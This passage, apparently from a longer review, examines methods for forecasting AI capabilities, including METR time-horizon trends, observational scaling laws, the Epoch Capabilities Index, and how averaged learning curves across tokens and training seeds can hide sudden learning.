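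The method may be more useful for comparing training recipes than for advance warning, because a factor of four in compute gives only modest warning. A second series of OpenLLaMA models, trained on different data, began to beat chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, as correctly predicted from the small models. The method also needs good training examples for the task. Snell and colleagues caution that finetuning may do less for agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps and may have to combine many skills. They do not know why finetuning moves the bend. It might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability the model already has.

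### When easy and hard questions cancel out

Wu and Lo looked for trends hidden by a flat average score. They tested 56 models and sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer based on the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct choice, counting only the listed choices. Below the scale at which accuracy began to rise sharply, larger models did worse on the hardest questions before starting to recover, while on the easiest questions they first improved and then got worse. These trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

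Wu and Lo think models first learn a plausible but wrong approach to the hard questions. One question asks where heat *doesn't* flow from, and small models tended to overlook the negation. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to a known pattern in which a model's errors on new data fall, rise and fall again as the model grows.

Some of this pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. A question counts as easy if models below the take-off gave its correct answer a high probability, and the same models supply the early part of each curve. One of the "easiest" questions is about what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which suggests that luck plays some part. The opposing trends also depend on the measure. When they used plain accuracy, the hard questions no longer showed a clear recovery, and three tasks without a sudden jump did not show the two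 patterns.

To make a forecast, they divided the questions into three groups and fitted separate curves to the easy and hard groups, using only models below the take-off. They then averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, while an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models missed it. On arithmetic, the ordinary curve also did reasonably well, though it missed the acceleration.

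Wu and Lo fitted their curves only to models that still failed, but they used the successful models to decide how to fit them. They located the take-off by eye in the full data and ended the fit there. They also chose a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a second-degree one for hard questions, to match the shapes they had seen. Higher degrees forecast poorly. Lowering the cut-off by a factor of about 1.6 in compute was enough to spoil the fifth-degree curve's forecast on MMLU. They tested the method on the larger models in their collection but left open how far below the take-off it can work. A forecaster who had only failing models would not know whether the take-off was close or would need a thousand times more compute.

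Wu and Lo also argue that many published fits include models already past the threshold, so these fits extend a rise that has begun and do not predict its start. This seems too harsh on PassUntil, one of their examples, because even its target model passed at most about 6% of the problems in the forecasting test. Their argument is a fair warning about other results, including OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a neural network that was trained on records of past experiments and whose predictions explained more than 95% of the variation in held-out scores. But the network was tested using standard splits of those records, which can leave large, successful models in the training data.

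### Evidence from other benchmarks

A model that scores at chance on one test may be improving steadily on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this to combine evidence from 77 public models in 21 families, without training new ones.

They began with a table of the models' scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the few directions along which the rows of a table differ most. Three directions captured about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%. Within a model family, a model's position along the first direction rose linearly with the logarithm of its training compute, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.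 They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a model's position along the three directions into its score on the target task.

This gives a forecaster far more data than a single model family could. A family often has only three to five sizes, and with so few points, a smooth but steep curve can look like a jump. With dozens of models, Ruan and colleagues found smooth curves on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

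They fitted the curves to 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and tested them on 30 models above that limit. The four main tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Forecasts from the three axes were much more accurate than forecasts from compute, which is a poor predictor across model families because some use it more efficiently than others. The team published its fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, where the forecasts again did well. One of these models, Llama 3.1 405B, has 58 times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Meta trained it on more text, so the gap in compute is much larger than 58-fold.

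Wu and Lo's objection partly applies here. Ruan and colleagues say their fits include models slightly above chance. On the arithmetic tasks, the original compute cut-off would have included so many nearly perfect models that the forecast would have been trivial, so they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of its original value. The results therefore support forecasting from the first signs of success more than forecasting from complete failure.

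The forecasts by Ruan and colleagues extend to models trained with much more compute, but they require benchmark scores from those models, so they could not have been made before the models were trained. To predict how well Llama 3.1 405B would unscramble words, Ruan and colleagues used its scores on standard benchmarks. They also accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks, using results from weaker models and GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests. They revised the paper in July 2024 to make clear that the predictions rest on benchmark scores and not on training compute.

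To forecast a model that does not yet exist, a forecaster must also estimate its position on the axes from its planned compute. The straight lines within families can provide that estimate, but only for a developer who keeps to the family's recipe. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a later extension that predicts across families but still needs results from smaller models in the target's own family. A new developer with a new recipe has no such models, so a forecaster would have to guess how efficiently that recipe turns compute into ability.

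## How is a calendar date read off a benchmark trend?

If a forecaster plots benchmark results against release date and fits a line through the best models released so far, the slope already combines growth in compute, better training and developers' choices about what to release. The forecaster therefore does not have to guess how efficiently a new training recipe uses compute.

The best-known calendar trend uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon is not capped at 100. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

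### From success rates to a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays professionals to do them as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Time Horizon 1.1, the set it used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of them and relied on an expert's estimate instead. METR then gives each AI model the tools to act as an agent and has it attempt every task six times.

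For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

The constant α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. At p = 50% the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). Suppose t is in minutes, α is 3.6 and β is 0.6. The model should then complete about 92% of 4-minute tasks, 50% of 64-minute tasks and 8% of 17-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 64 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 13 minutes.

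METR warns against several misreadings. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI works on its own. The people doing the timed tasks know nothing about the project beforehand, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, but the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

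### From time horizons to a date

METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the models that led the field and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and METR reports its slope as a doubling time, D. If a model released on date d₀ has a horizon of h₀, the trend reaches a chosen horizon h* on the date

d* = d₀ + D·log₂(h*/h₀)

One example of a target is a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. To reach the target, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings. The first three doubling times below come from METR (2026), which published them in January with the enlarged task set. The last two come from Poleg, who charts METR's results file up to April.

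| Models in the trend | Doubling time (days) | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024, January estimate | 89 | January 2027 |
| Since 2023, January estimate | 131 | June 2027 |
| Since 2019, January estimate | 196 | February 2028 |
| Since 2023, later file | 129 | June 2027 |
| Since 2019, later file | 188 | January 2028 |

The January estimates predate METR's correction of 3 March 2026, which fixed a mistake in its curve fitting and lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The later figures barely change the dates. Poleg gives no update for the trend since 2024, the one that produces the earliest date.

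The choice of starting year moves the date by thirteen months, and statistical error adds more uncertainty. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which spreads the June 2027 date from March to October of that year. The starting horizon is even less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from 5.3 hours puts the crossing in November 2027, and starting from 66 hours puts it in July 2026. A forecaster can reduce this noise by starting from the fitted line instead of the latest model's measured horizon, but if the model really is above the line, the forecast date will be too late.

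Requiring a higher success rate also delays the date. In the example with β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so an 80% horizon of 167 hours would arrive about ten months after the 50% one, in April 2028.

All of these dates lie far beyond what Time Horizon 1.1 can measure. METR calls its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so 3.4 of the 3.8 doublings are in a range the tasks cannot reliably measure. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the task set as nearly saturated. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according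 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

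Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025. If the curve is right, the horizon was already approaching a ceiling.

The S-curve had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% miss the same weight for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons dominate the squared error. They also judged the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

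Their second model gives a reason to expect a plateau. They treat the horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the basic language model and one from post-training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering. Each ability follows its own S-curve. When the first levels off, rapid gains in the second can keep the product growing almost exponentially for a while. They put the two midpoints in November 2024 and June 2026. Progress would then flatten without another breakthrough of the same size. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and falls below it afterwards.

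METR explains on its web page why it doesn't fit an S-curve, though it doesn't name this paper. METR has seen no sign of growth slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling.

Later results count heavily against the simple S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR's estimates near that point, around June 2025, were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, so the ceiling would be a little over three hours. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is well above that. The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast starts to differ from METR's only in mid-2026. The continued growth reported in November is evidence against a plateau, but it covers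 only a few months of the disputed period.

### Does a doubling always mean the same thing?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models in their analysis. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so human time is of little use in predicting which of these tasks will be hard for an AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

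Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on held-out families of tasks better than a straight line did on all twelve of their measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it is weaker evidence about the latest models. METR had earlier tried flexible curves without success, and Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate curve to each model. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. Across the whole range of tasks, the time a task takes humans is still a good guide to its difficulty.

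The bigger problem for a dated forecast is that no existing task takes people longer than about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same straight line. Another flat stretch would make the date of the 167-hour horizon earlier, and a steep one would make it later. METR would have to build longer tasks to find out which is right.

### What the curve leaves out about failure

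Some analysts have used the same success curves to estimate how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that the risk is the same for each minute the task would take a human, which gives each agent a half-life. In 2026 he concluded that the risk falls as the task goes on. If so, agents might succeed at very long tasks more often than a constant risk would imply.

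In the preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves that the curve cannot support this conclusion. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so averaging over easy and hard tasks can make the risk appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. In Zhao's model, the curve for succeeding on both of two attempts has the same shape as the curve for succeeding on one, but is shifted towards shorter tasks. The size of the shift shows how the risk changes within a task. The table applies Zhao's formula to tasks exactly as long as the agent's 50% horizon, assuming one possible slope for the success curve.

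| Risk of failure within a task | One attempt succeeds | Two attempts both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 50% | 36% |
| Rising | 50% | 43% |

If the risk rises within tasks, the same overall curve requires larger differences in difficulty between tasks. Two attempts at one task then tend to have the same outcome, so both succeed more often.

Zhao applied this to METR's records of individual attempts and found no evidence that the risk falls within tasks for any model. In the older data, the risk appeared to rise for all five leading models. In the newer data, it at first appeared to rise for nine of ten, but for none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that attempts are independent once the task is fixed, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, and that a short task behaves like the opening part of a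 long one. These assumptions can't be verified from the data, so the proof about what can't be inferred from the curve is more secure than the finding about the models in METR's records.

All three patterns produce the same curve, so they give the same date for a 50% horizon. The difference matters to someone who needs an agent to succeed repeatedly. Zhao cites an analysis in which the horizon for a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. At 131 days per doubling, that delays the date by more than five months.

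### Benchmark tasks and real work

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR itself reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' tasks show how large the gap may be. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By METR's measure, a model released in February already had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person about 12 hours.

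These figures can be converted into rough 50% horizons by placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint and drawing a logistic curve through the two points. The horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates. But the starting point is so much lower that the same extrapolation would not reach 167 hours until the middle of 2029. With only two points per curve, this illustrates how much the choice of tasks matters and is not a reliable forecast. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures, also reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

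In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses company data to argue that the growth rate is lower too. He finds that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His objection is strongest against forecasts of when AI will do a month of ordinary work. It is weaker against forecasts about well-specified tasks that a program can check, which may include some dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer system.

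### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second calendar trend draws on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, places models and benchmarks on a common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, it uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows

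score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − B)))

where C is the model's ability, B is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. This also lets the index continue after an individual benchmark reaches its ceiling, provided that harder ones replace it.

Nguyen and Fithian note the disadvantage that a point on the index has no plain meaning, unlike an hour of human work. Forecasting a capability therefore requires a second curve linking the index to success on the task, much as forecasting a score from loss requires a curve linking the two.

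The date is simpler to calculate than for time horizons because the trend is a straight line in the index itself. Epoch estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report. A threshold 28 points above today's best model is two years away at the first rate and about 20 months away at the second.

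Both calculations assume a constant rate, and there is some evidence that it has increased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on its benchmark index as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes unreleased models. If a trend of 14 points a year sped up by the same factor, those 28 points would take about 13 months.

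METR estimates that about 80% of the acceleration comes from the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though it is very unsure of that share. If this is correct, better models speed up the development of the next ones, and a straight line fitted to past results will tend to give dates that are too late. The evidence is hard to check from outside because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also cautions that the index covers easily verified tasks, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

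### How dated forecasts have turned out

METR's 2025 paper gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and put the horizon of o3, released in April 2025, at around 110 minutes. Extending that trend from o3 gives a horizon of just under five hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a wide interval, and the forecast falls slightly below the bottom of that interval. The paper had noted that growth might have accelerated since 2024, and a forecast that assumed faster growth would have been closer.

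The seven-month estimate of the doubling time over the whole period since 2019 has hardly changed. It was a poor forecast because recent growth was faster than the long-run average, but some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with METR's old task set and 131 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR considers the new set better but says it measures a slightly different trend.

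On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she allowed for faster growth. Less than two months later, after METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. Time Horizon 1.1 cannot show when models passed 24 hours, since that is above its reliable range.

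*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Pimpale and colleagues, made dated predictions for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with a fixed maximum score. They extrapolated a general ability rating by release date, then converted it into a benchmark score. For the start of 2026, they predicted scores of 54% for agents with simple supporting software and 87% for the best agents. They warned that leaving out recent gains from letting models compute for longer might make the forecasts too low.

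The first prediction was indeed too low, since several models with minimal supporting software were scoring above 70% by then. The second was somewhat too high. The best result any major developer had announced was about 81%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

The second miss is hard to judge because the benchmark has flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so an agent that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores.

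## What does an averaged curve hide about individual runs?

Psychologists had trouble with averaged curves long before AI researchers did. In a typical learning experiment, they train a group of animals or people and plot the group's average performance in each block of trials. The plot usually rises smoothly, which suggests that each member of the group improved gradually. The review *Slow or sudden* recounts that Krechevsky argued in the 1930s that only the study of individuals yields valid information about behaviour. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn rules, reports that Estes warned in 1956 that a mean curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves, so averaged data generally cannot reveal the shape of individual learning.

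Suppose, for example, that ten people are sorting pictures into two groups by a hidden rule. Each person scores 50% by guessing until they discover the rule, and then makes no more mistakes. If one person discovers it in each block, the group average rises by five points per block, from 50% to 100%. After five blocks the average is 75%, a score that no one in the group ever gets.

In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam systematically examined individual records and found that many animals had learned abruptly and at different times, although the group averages were smooth. But abrupt learning is not universal. Harris took the type of curve they had suggested and fitted it to data from individual rats learning to approach a food dispenser. The rats often started responding late, but their response rate then rose fairly gradually. A model in which learning grows steadily from the first trial,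 but affects behaviour only after it passes a threshold, fitted the data equally well. Individual records are therefore necessary to find out how learning proceeds, but they may not show why an animal started responding late.

A loss or benchmark score is an average over test items, even for a single model, and some curves also average over several runs. Either kind of averaging can make sudden changes look gradual, but the two cause different problems for a forecaster.

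### Averaging over test items

The loss on held-out text is among the smoothest curves in AI. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, a recent preprint, split it into the losses on individual tokens, each in its own context. A typical token's loss stays high while the model cannot predict it, falls over a short stretch of training and then levels off. They describe the loss on token i as

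ℓᵢ(a) ≈ bᵢ + Δᵢ·(1 − σ(λᵢ(a − τᵢ)))

Here a is the position in the run, bᵢ is the level where the token's loss ends up, and σ is a logistic curve from 0 to 1. Δᵢ is the size of the fall in loss and λᵢ is its sharpness. τᵢ is the midpoint of the fall, which Wang and colleagues call the learning time. It differs slightly from an onset, which is the point where the model crosses a chosen score.

The slope of a token's loss is close to zero except for a brief pulse around its learning time. Let g be the average shape of this pulse, after shifting every token's pulse so that they all line up, and let p(τ) be the distribution of learning times. If the pulses all have roughly the same shape, the total loss L falls at the rate

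−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ)·g(a − τ) dτ

This operation, called a convolution, places one copy of the pulse at each learning time and adds the copies up. Since the pulses are short, the speed at which the total loss falls at any moment depends mainly on how many tokens the model is learning then.

Sudden drops in the loss on individual tokens can average out to a power law. Suppose a test text has 1,000 tokens, and the loss on each drops from 5 to 1 the moment the model learns it. If 400 tokens are still unlearned at step 1,000, 200 at step 2,000 and 100 at step 4,000, the mean loss is 2.6, then 1.8, then 1.4. The gap between the mean and its floor of 1 halves each time the number of training steps doubles, which is a power law with an exponent of 1, even though no single token's loss follows that curve.

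Wang and colleagues used more than 110 runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens, but no single run reached both maximums. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens to study learning over time. In 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model, they varied the amount of training text from 1 to 35 billion tokens. In another 60 runs, they varied model size from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters and trained each model on 10 billion tokens. In these last two experiments, each curve joins results from separate models, so a token's "learning time" is the amount of data or the model size at which well-tuned models start to predict it.

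In all three experiments, the curve rebuilt from learning times and a shared pulse closely matched the measured slope of the loss. Wang and colleagues report a numerical measure of fit only for a much smaller model, which had 19 million parameters and was trained on 3 billion tokens. Across four combinations of training data and method of splitting text into tokens, the rebuilt curve explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the slope. The learning times and the pulse came from the same run as the slope, so this result isn't a forecast.

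The evidence for a shared pulse also relies on averaging. Wang and colleagues compared average pulses for seven kinds of text, including web pages, mathematics and code, and found almost identical shapes. Each average covers many tokens, so individual tokens could differ more than the averages do. Rebuilding the curve requires only that the average shape stay the same from early to late learning times.

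Two further experiments give better evidence that learning times determine the shape of the curve. In one, a small model learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths. When all the lengths were equally common in training, the model mastered them from shortest to longest, and the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. In the other, Wang and colleagues gave a partly trained language model more of the text whose tokens it was due to learn next, and its loss on held-out text fell 11% faster.

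In the large run, the model tended to learn common tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that needed a long context. It also learned general text and books early, and reasoning and code late. A small fall in loss near the end of a run may therefore include a large improvement at programming.

A capability that depends on only a few tokens may barely affect the mean loss. In the invented example, if 10 of the 1,000 tokens determine whether the model can add, learning all ten lowers the mean loss by just 0.04. This is one reason a good forecast of loss can still predict a score poorly.

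Different training runs seem to learn much the same things from ordinary text. When Wang and colleagues repeated the large run with two other seeds, the drops for the example tokens they followed came at similar points each time. If runs differed greatly in what they learned, averaging over items would matter less, because no forecaster could predict the order in which a run learns them. On some other skills, runs with different seeds do end up with very different results.

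### Averaging over runs

Zhao and colleagues designed their addition experiment to expose such differences, using 200 seeds for each model size. They have since published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The models trained on sums of numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. To make the longer sums learnable, the researchers had the models write their answers backwards and added markers showing the position of each digit. They varied either the number of layers or the width of each layer. They measured width in attention heads, the components that select which earlier parts of the text to use.

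The scores fell into two clusters, one near zero and one much higher, which explains why the most common score (the mode) jumped as the models grew while the mean rose more gradually. If the share of successful runs rises from 45% to 55%, for example, the mean rises by about ten points at most, but the mode goes from near zero to the score of a successful run. Scores within the upper cluster also improved with model size, mostly gradually.

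A scaling plot with one run per size shows a single draw from these clusters at each size. It shows a breakthrough if one draw comes from the lower cluster and the next from the upper, and a smooth trend if successive draws come from the same cluster. In a similar experiment on counting, with 250 seeds per size, Zhao and colleagues found examples of both kinds of plot. They picked the most extreme examples, which don't show how common each kind is.

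The experiment also points to a real lower limit on model size. With eight heads per layer, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, and with six layers, they first appeared at two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity needed for the task. The split into two clusters appeared abruptly there, even though most runs still failed. Confidence in the limit depends on the number of seeds. If all 200 runs of a given size fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and a larger experiment might find a success.

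The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the clusters. Their finding doesn't fully support either side of the dispute over emergent abilities, because the difference between a model that can add and one that can't is real, but the model size at which the jump appears in a single plot depends partly on chance.

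The mean can even move in the opposite direction to the skill of successful models. On the counting task, mean accuracy fell and then rose as the models became wider. The successful runs improved steadily with width, but the mean fell at first because fewer runs succeeded. Anyone who extrapolated that decline would have wrongly concluded that wider models count less well once they have learned to count.

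To test larger models with less compute than training each one from scratch would take, Zhao and colleagues started with two trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole network further on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They describe training 80 such copies per data mix, although their appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

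With 5% exam questions in the mix, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero on MMLU. With 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. The larger model needed fewer exam questions, and at 10% none of its copies were in the group near zero. At 10%, the smaller model's loss on the exam questions also split into clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution.

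This is weaker evidence than 80 independent training runs would be. All the copies of a model inherit nearly everything from one earlier run, in which the model had already learned to answer such questions. Resetting the top layers only imitates independent pretraining, and fully independent runs might vary more or less. The split is also mainly about answer format, because a score near zero is worse than guessing and means the copy did not produce a valid answer. The experiment shows that copies can differ in whether they relearn how to take a multiple-choice test, but it is only weak evidence about whether independent runs would differ in knowledge or reasoning.

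### What a mean of 50% implies for the next run

Suppose a laboratory reports that its runs at a certain size average 50% on a task. Every run may have scored 50%, or half may have scored 100% and half 0%. The laboratory now plans another run with the same settings and a new seed.

| | Every run scores 50% | Half score 100%, half score 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of the next run | 50% | 50% |
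| Chance that it reaches a threshold of 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that it reaches a threshold of 80% | 0% | 50% |
| Typical error of a forecast of 50% | 0 points | 50 points |
| Chance that at least one of four new runs reaches 80% | 0% | 94% |

The first case is safer both for a developer who needs 40% and for a government worried about a model that reaches 80%. In the second case, the developer can learn little from a failed run about whether to give up on that size, since changing the seed may be enough.

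Zhao and colleagues found something close to both cases in an experiment on English grammar. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule and a shortcut based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, a model that always used the correct rule scored 100% and one that always used the shortcut scored zero. With three layers, the scores of the 80 runs clustered around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored zero. The six-layer models applied a rule more consistently, but it was harder to predict which rule any one of them would apply.

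Even mean accuracy did not always change smoothly in this experiment. It jumped from near zero to about 80% when Zhao and colleagues increased the share of training sentences favouring the correct rule to 10%. Averaging over runs smooths a curve only if the share of successful runs changes gradually.

Two clusters also complicate the interpretation of a fitted slope. If q is the share of runs that succeed, s is their average score and f is the average score of the rest, then

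mean = q·s + (1 − q)·f

Suppose failed runs score zero (f = 0) and the mean rises from 40% to 60% when the model size doubles. Successful runs may always score 100%, with their share rising from 40% to 60%. Or 80% of runs may succeed at both sizes, with their average score rising from 50% to 75%. The fitted slope is the same in both cases, but in the second the mean can't exceed 80% unless more runs succeed, and a forecaster can't see that ceiling in the averaged curve.

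### Why the slope doesn't reveal the cause

Knowing what happens inside individual runs would let a forecaster predict more than the mean, but the shape of the averaged curve is not enough to work this out. In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) shows mathematically that three different causes can produce the same power-law shape.

The first is the frequency of situations. If a learner masters each situation the first time it comes up, and all situations are equally common, its error falls exponentially. If the k-th most common situation instead occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+β), the same learner's error after D examples falls as D^(−β/(1+β)), because rare situations keep turning up for the first time. When β is 1, four times as many examples halve the error.

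If each learner's error falls exponentially and their rates of learning follow a gamma distribution (a common family of skewed curves), the group's average error follows a power law. A single learner's error can also follow a power law if it is the sum of many components that shrink exponentially at different rates. Novikov concludes that one cannot infer a learner's inner structure from its learning curve.

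His model of situations is, as he partly acknowledges, too simple to describe a language model, because it treats each situation as either mastered or not and leaves out generalization between situations. But a few simple counterexamples are enough to show that the inference is invalid. They don't count against the work of Wang and colleagues, who examined individual tokens and changed the training data instead of relying on the shape of the total.

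The ambiguity matters even to a forecaster who doesn't care about mechanisms. In an invented example, the average error is 1/(1 + t), where t is the number of training steps divided by 10,000. After 30,000 steps, the average error is 25%. The table shows three kinds of individual run, each of which averages to exactly this curve.

| What happens in each run | Runs with an error above 50% at step 30,000 | Runs with an error below 10% at step 30,000 |
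|---|---|---|
| The error follows the averaged curve | 0% | 0% |
| The error shrinks exponentially, at a rate that differs between runs | 21% | 46% |
| The error drops from 100% to zero all at once | 25% | 75% |

Runs that each learn a task suddenly, but at different steps, can produce any averaged curve that falls steadily from 100% to zero. The share of runs that have not yet learned the task only has to equal the height of the curve at each step. A forecaster therefore can't use a smooth average, however precisely measured, to rule out sudden learning.

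The cause of the slope also affects which changes to the run schedule would help. If rare situations are holding back progress, adding more examples of them should help, but if the slope comes from differences between runs, starting more runs and keeping the best would be more effective. A forecaster who has only the averaged curve cannot tell how much sooner either change would produce the first success.

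### When the average is the right thing to forecast

The average is a good forecast for a single run when runs differ little. The copies of Qwen split into clusters on MMLU, but their training losses formed a single, nearly symmetrical peak, so the loss of one more copy would probably have been close to the mean. In the Pythia runs, average accuracy on the standard question sets also hardly changed with the seed. Overall loss and broad benchmark scores are therefore safer targets for a fitted trend than a single skill.

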